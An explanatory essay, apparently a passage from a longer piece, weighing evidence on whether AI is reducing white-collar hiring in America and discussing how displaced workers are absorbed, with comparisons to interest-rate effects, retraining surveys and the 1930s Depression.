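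In November 2026 Axios reported an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs, and the report treats AI as only a possible cause. The Burning Glass Institute has also described AI as narrowing entry-level access to office careers.

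A trend is an unreliable baseline, because firms may have hired unusually many office workers in 2021 and 2022 and then corrected for it. The fall of 700,000 is a more reliable measure. It took about as long as the fall in the extreme scenario and was about a thirtieth of the size.

Figures for the whole economy show little sign that AI is displacing workers. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. Other studies find that the mix of occupations has barely changed. But unemployment figures for an occupation count only people who used to work in it, so SIEPR's comparison would miss graduates who have never had a job, the people whom the Stanford and Burning Glass studies describe.

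The main rival explanation is interest rates, which rose steeply in 2022 and 2023. Research reviewed by Brookings found that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Software and finance firms are sensitive to borrowing costs and also employ many exposed workers. Danish researchers found a similar decline among young workers, but it was no larger in firms that had adopted AI.

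A hiring freeze hurts entrants more than incumbents whatever its cause, so the age gap alone can't show whether AI is responsible. Interest rates probably explain much of what happened up to 2023, but they are a poorer explanation for a gap that was still widening in 2026, after agents had come into wide use. The Danish study is the strongest evidence against AI as the cause, though it covers a period when most firms used AI lightly.

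Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that since language models arrived, job-finding and job-switching rates have fallen more for workers with high exposure to AI and high adoption of it than for other workers. These workers have also changed what they do within their existing jobs more than others have. So far, workers in exposed jobs seem to be adapting where they are, which helps them while the job lasts, but those who lose such jobs are finding it harder to get another.

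### Why it matters that everything happens at once

Displaced workers' prospects depend on how widely job losses are spread as well as how fast they happen. If a country loses a tenth of its jobs in a year because every textile mill closes, the weavers can look for work in shops, hospitals and building firms that are hiring as usual. If every employer instead cuts a tenth of its staff that year, jobs disappear just as fast, but the people laid off have nowhere to apply.

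Nearly all the good evidence on what absorbs displaced workers comes from comparing places that a change hit with places it spared, as the studies of the dial telephone and of Chinese imports did. This works because most of the economy carries on as before and keeps providing whatever the affected places receive from it. If AI changed every place at once, there would be no unaffected places to compare with or for workers to move to.

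The things that absorb displaced workers also depend on one another. Moving helps a laid-off worker only if some industry is growing where they move. Hospitals in the factory towns may have hired partly because taxpayers elsewhere were still earning and paying for Medicare. Sweden's public payroll stopped growing when a banking crisis cut the wages the government taxed. Working hours have fallen most easily when hourly pay was rising, and pay rises when employers compete for staff.

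Schooling depends more than most other ways of absorbing workers on there being jobs elsewhere. High schools absorbed teenagers, who then went to work in offices that needed typists. Even in better times, graduates often don't find jobs that require their schooling. According to a Bipartisan Policy Center analysis reported by The Washington Times (2026), half of those who earned bachelor's degrees between 2012 and 2021 were working a year later in jobs that did not require one, and nearly three in four of that half still were after a decade.

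Retraining was the most popular policy among economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues. About 72 percent supported it, while only 14 percent supported a job guarantee, although they expected the guarantee to do the most for labour force participation. Retraining is cheap and has worked where employers were short of trained staff, but several of the economists worried that large-scale displacement could overwhelm such programmes.

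In the early 1930s, America came closest to losing every outlet for displaced workers at once. Cities had stopped hiring, and quotas had closed most of the routes abroad. Farms and high schools still took people in, but neither led to many jobs until the government began ordering weapons.

Output would be rising during an AI shock, unlike in the Depression. Whether that growth helped displaced office workers would depend on taxing the owners of capital, who receive almost all of the extra income in the extreme scenario.

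It may also be politically easier to respond to a shock that hits everyone than to one that ruins a few towns. Many of the people Karger and colleagues surveyed thought rapid progress would make new safety-net programmes more likely, and some thought it would make a universal basic income inevitable. The Depression partly supports this view, since it led to the WPA and Social Security. But Congress and Roosevelt created both in 1935, almost six years after the crash, and the whole extreme scenario takes three and a half years.
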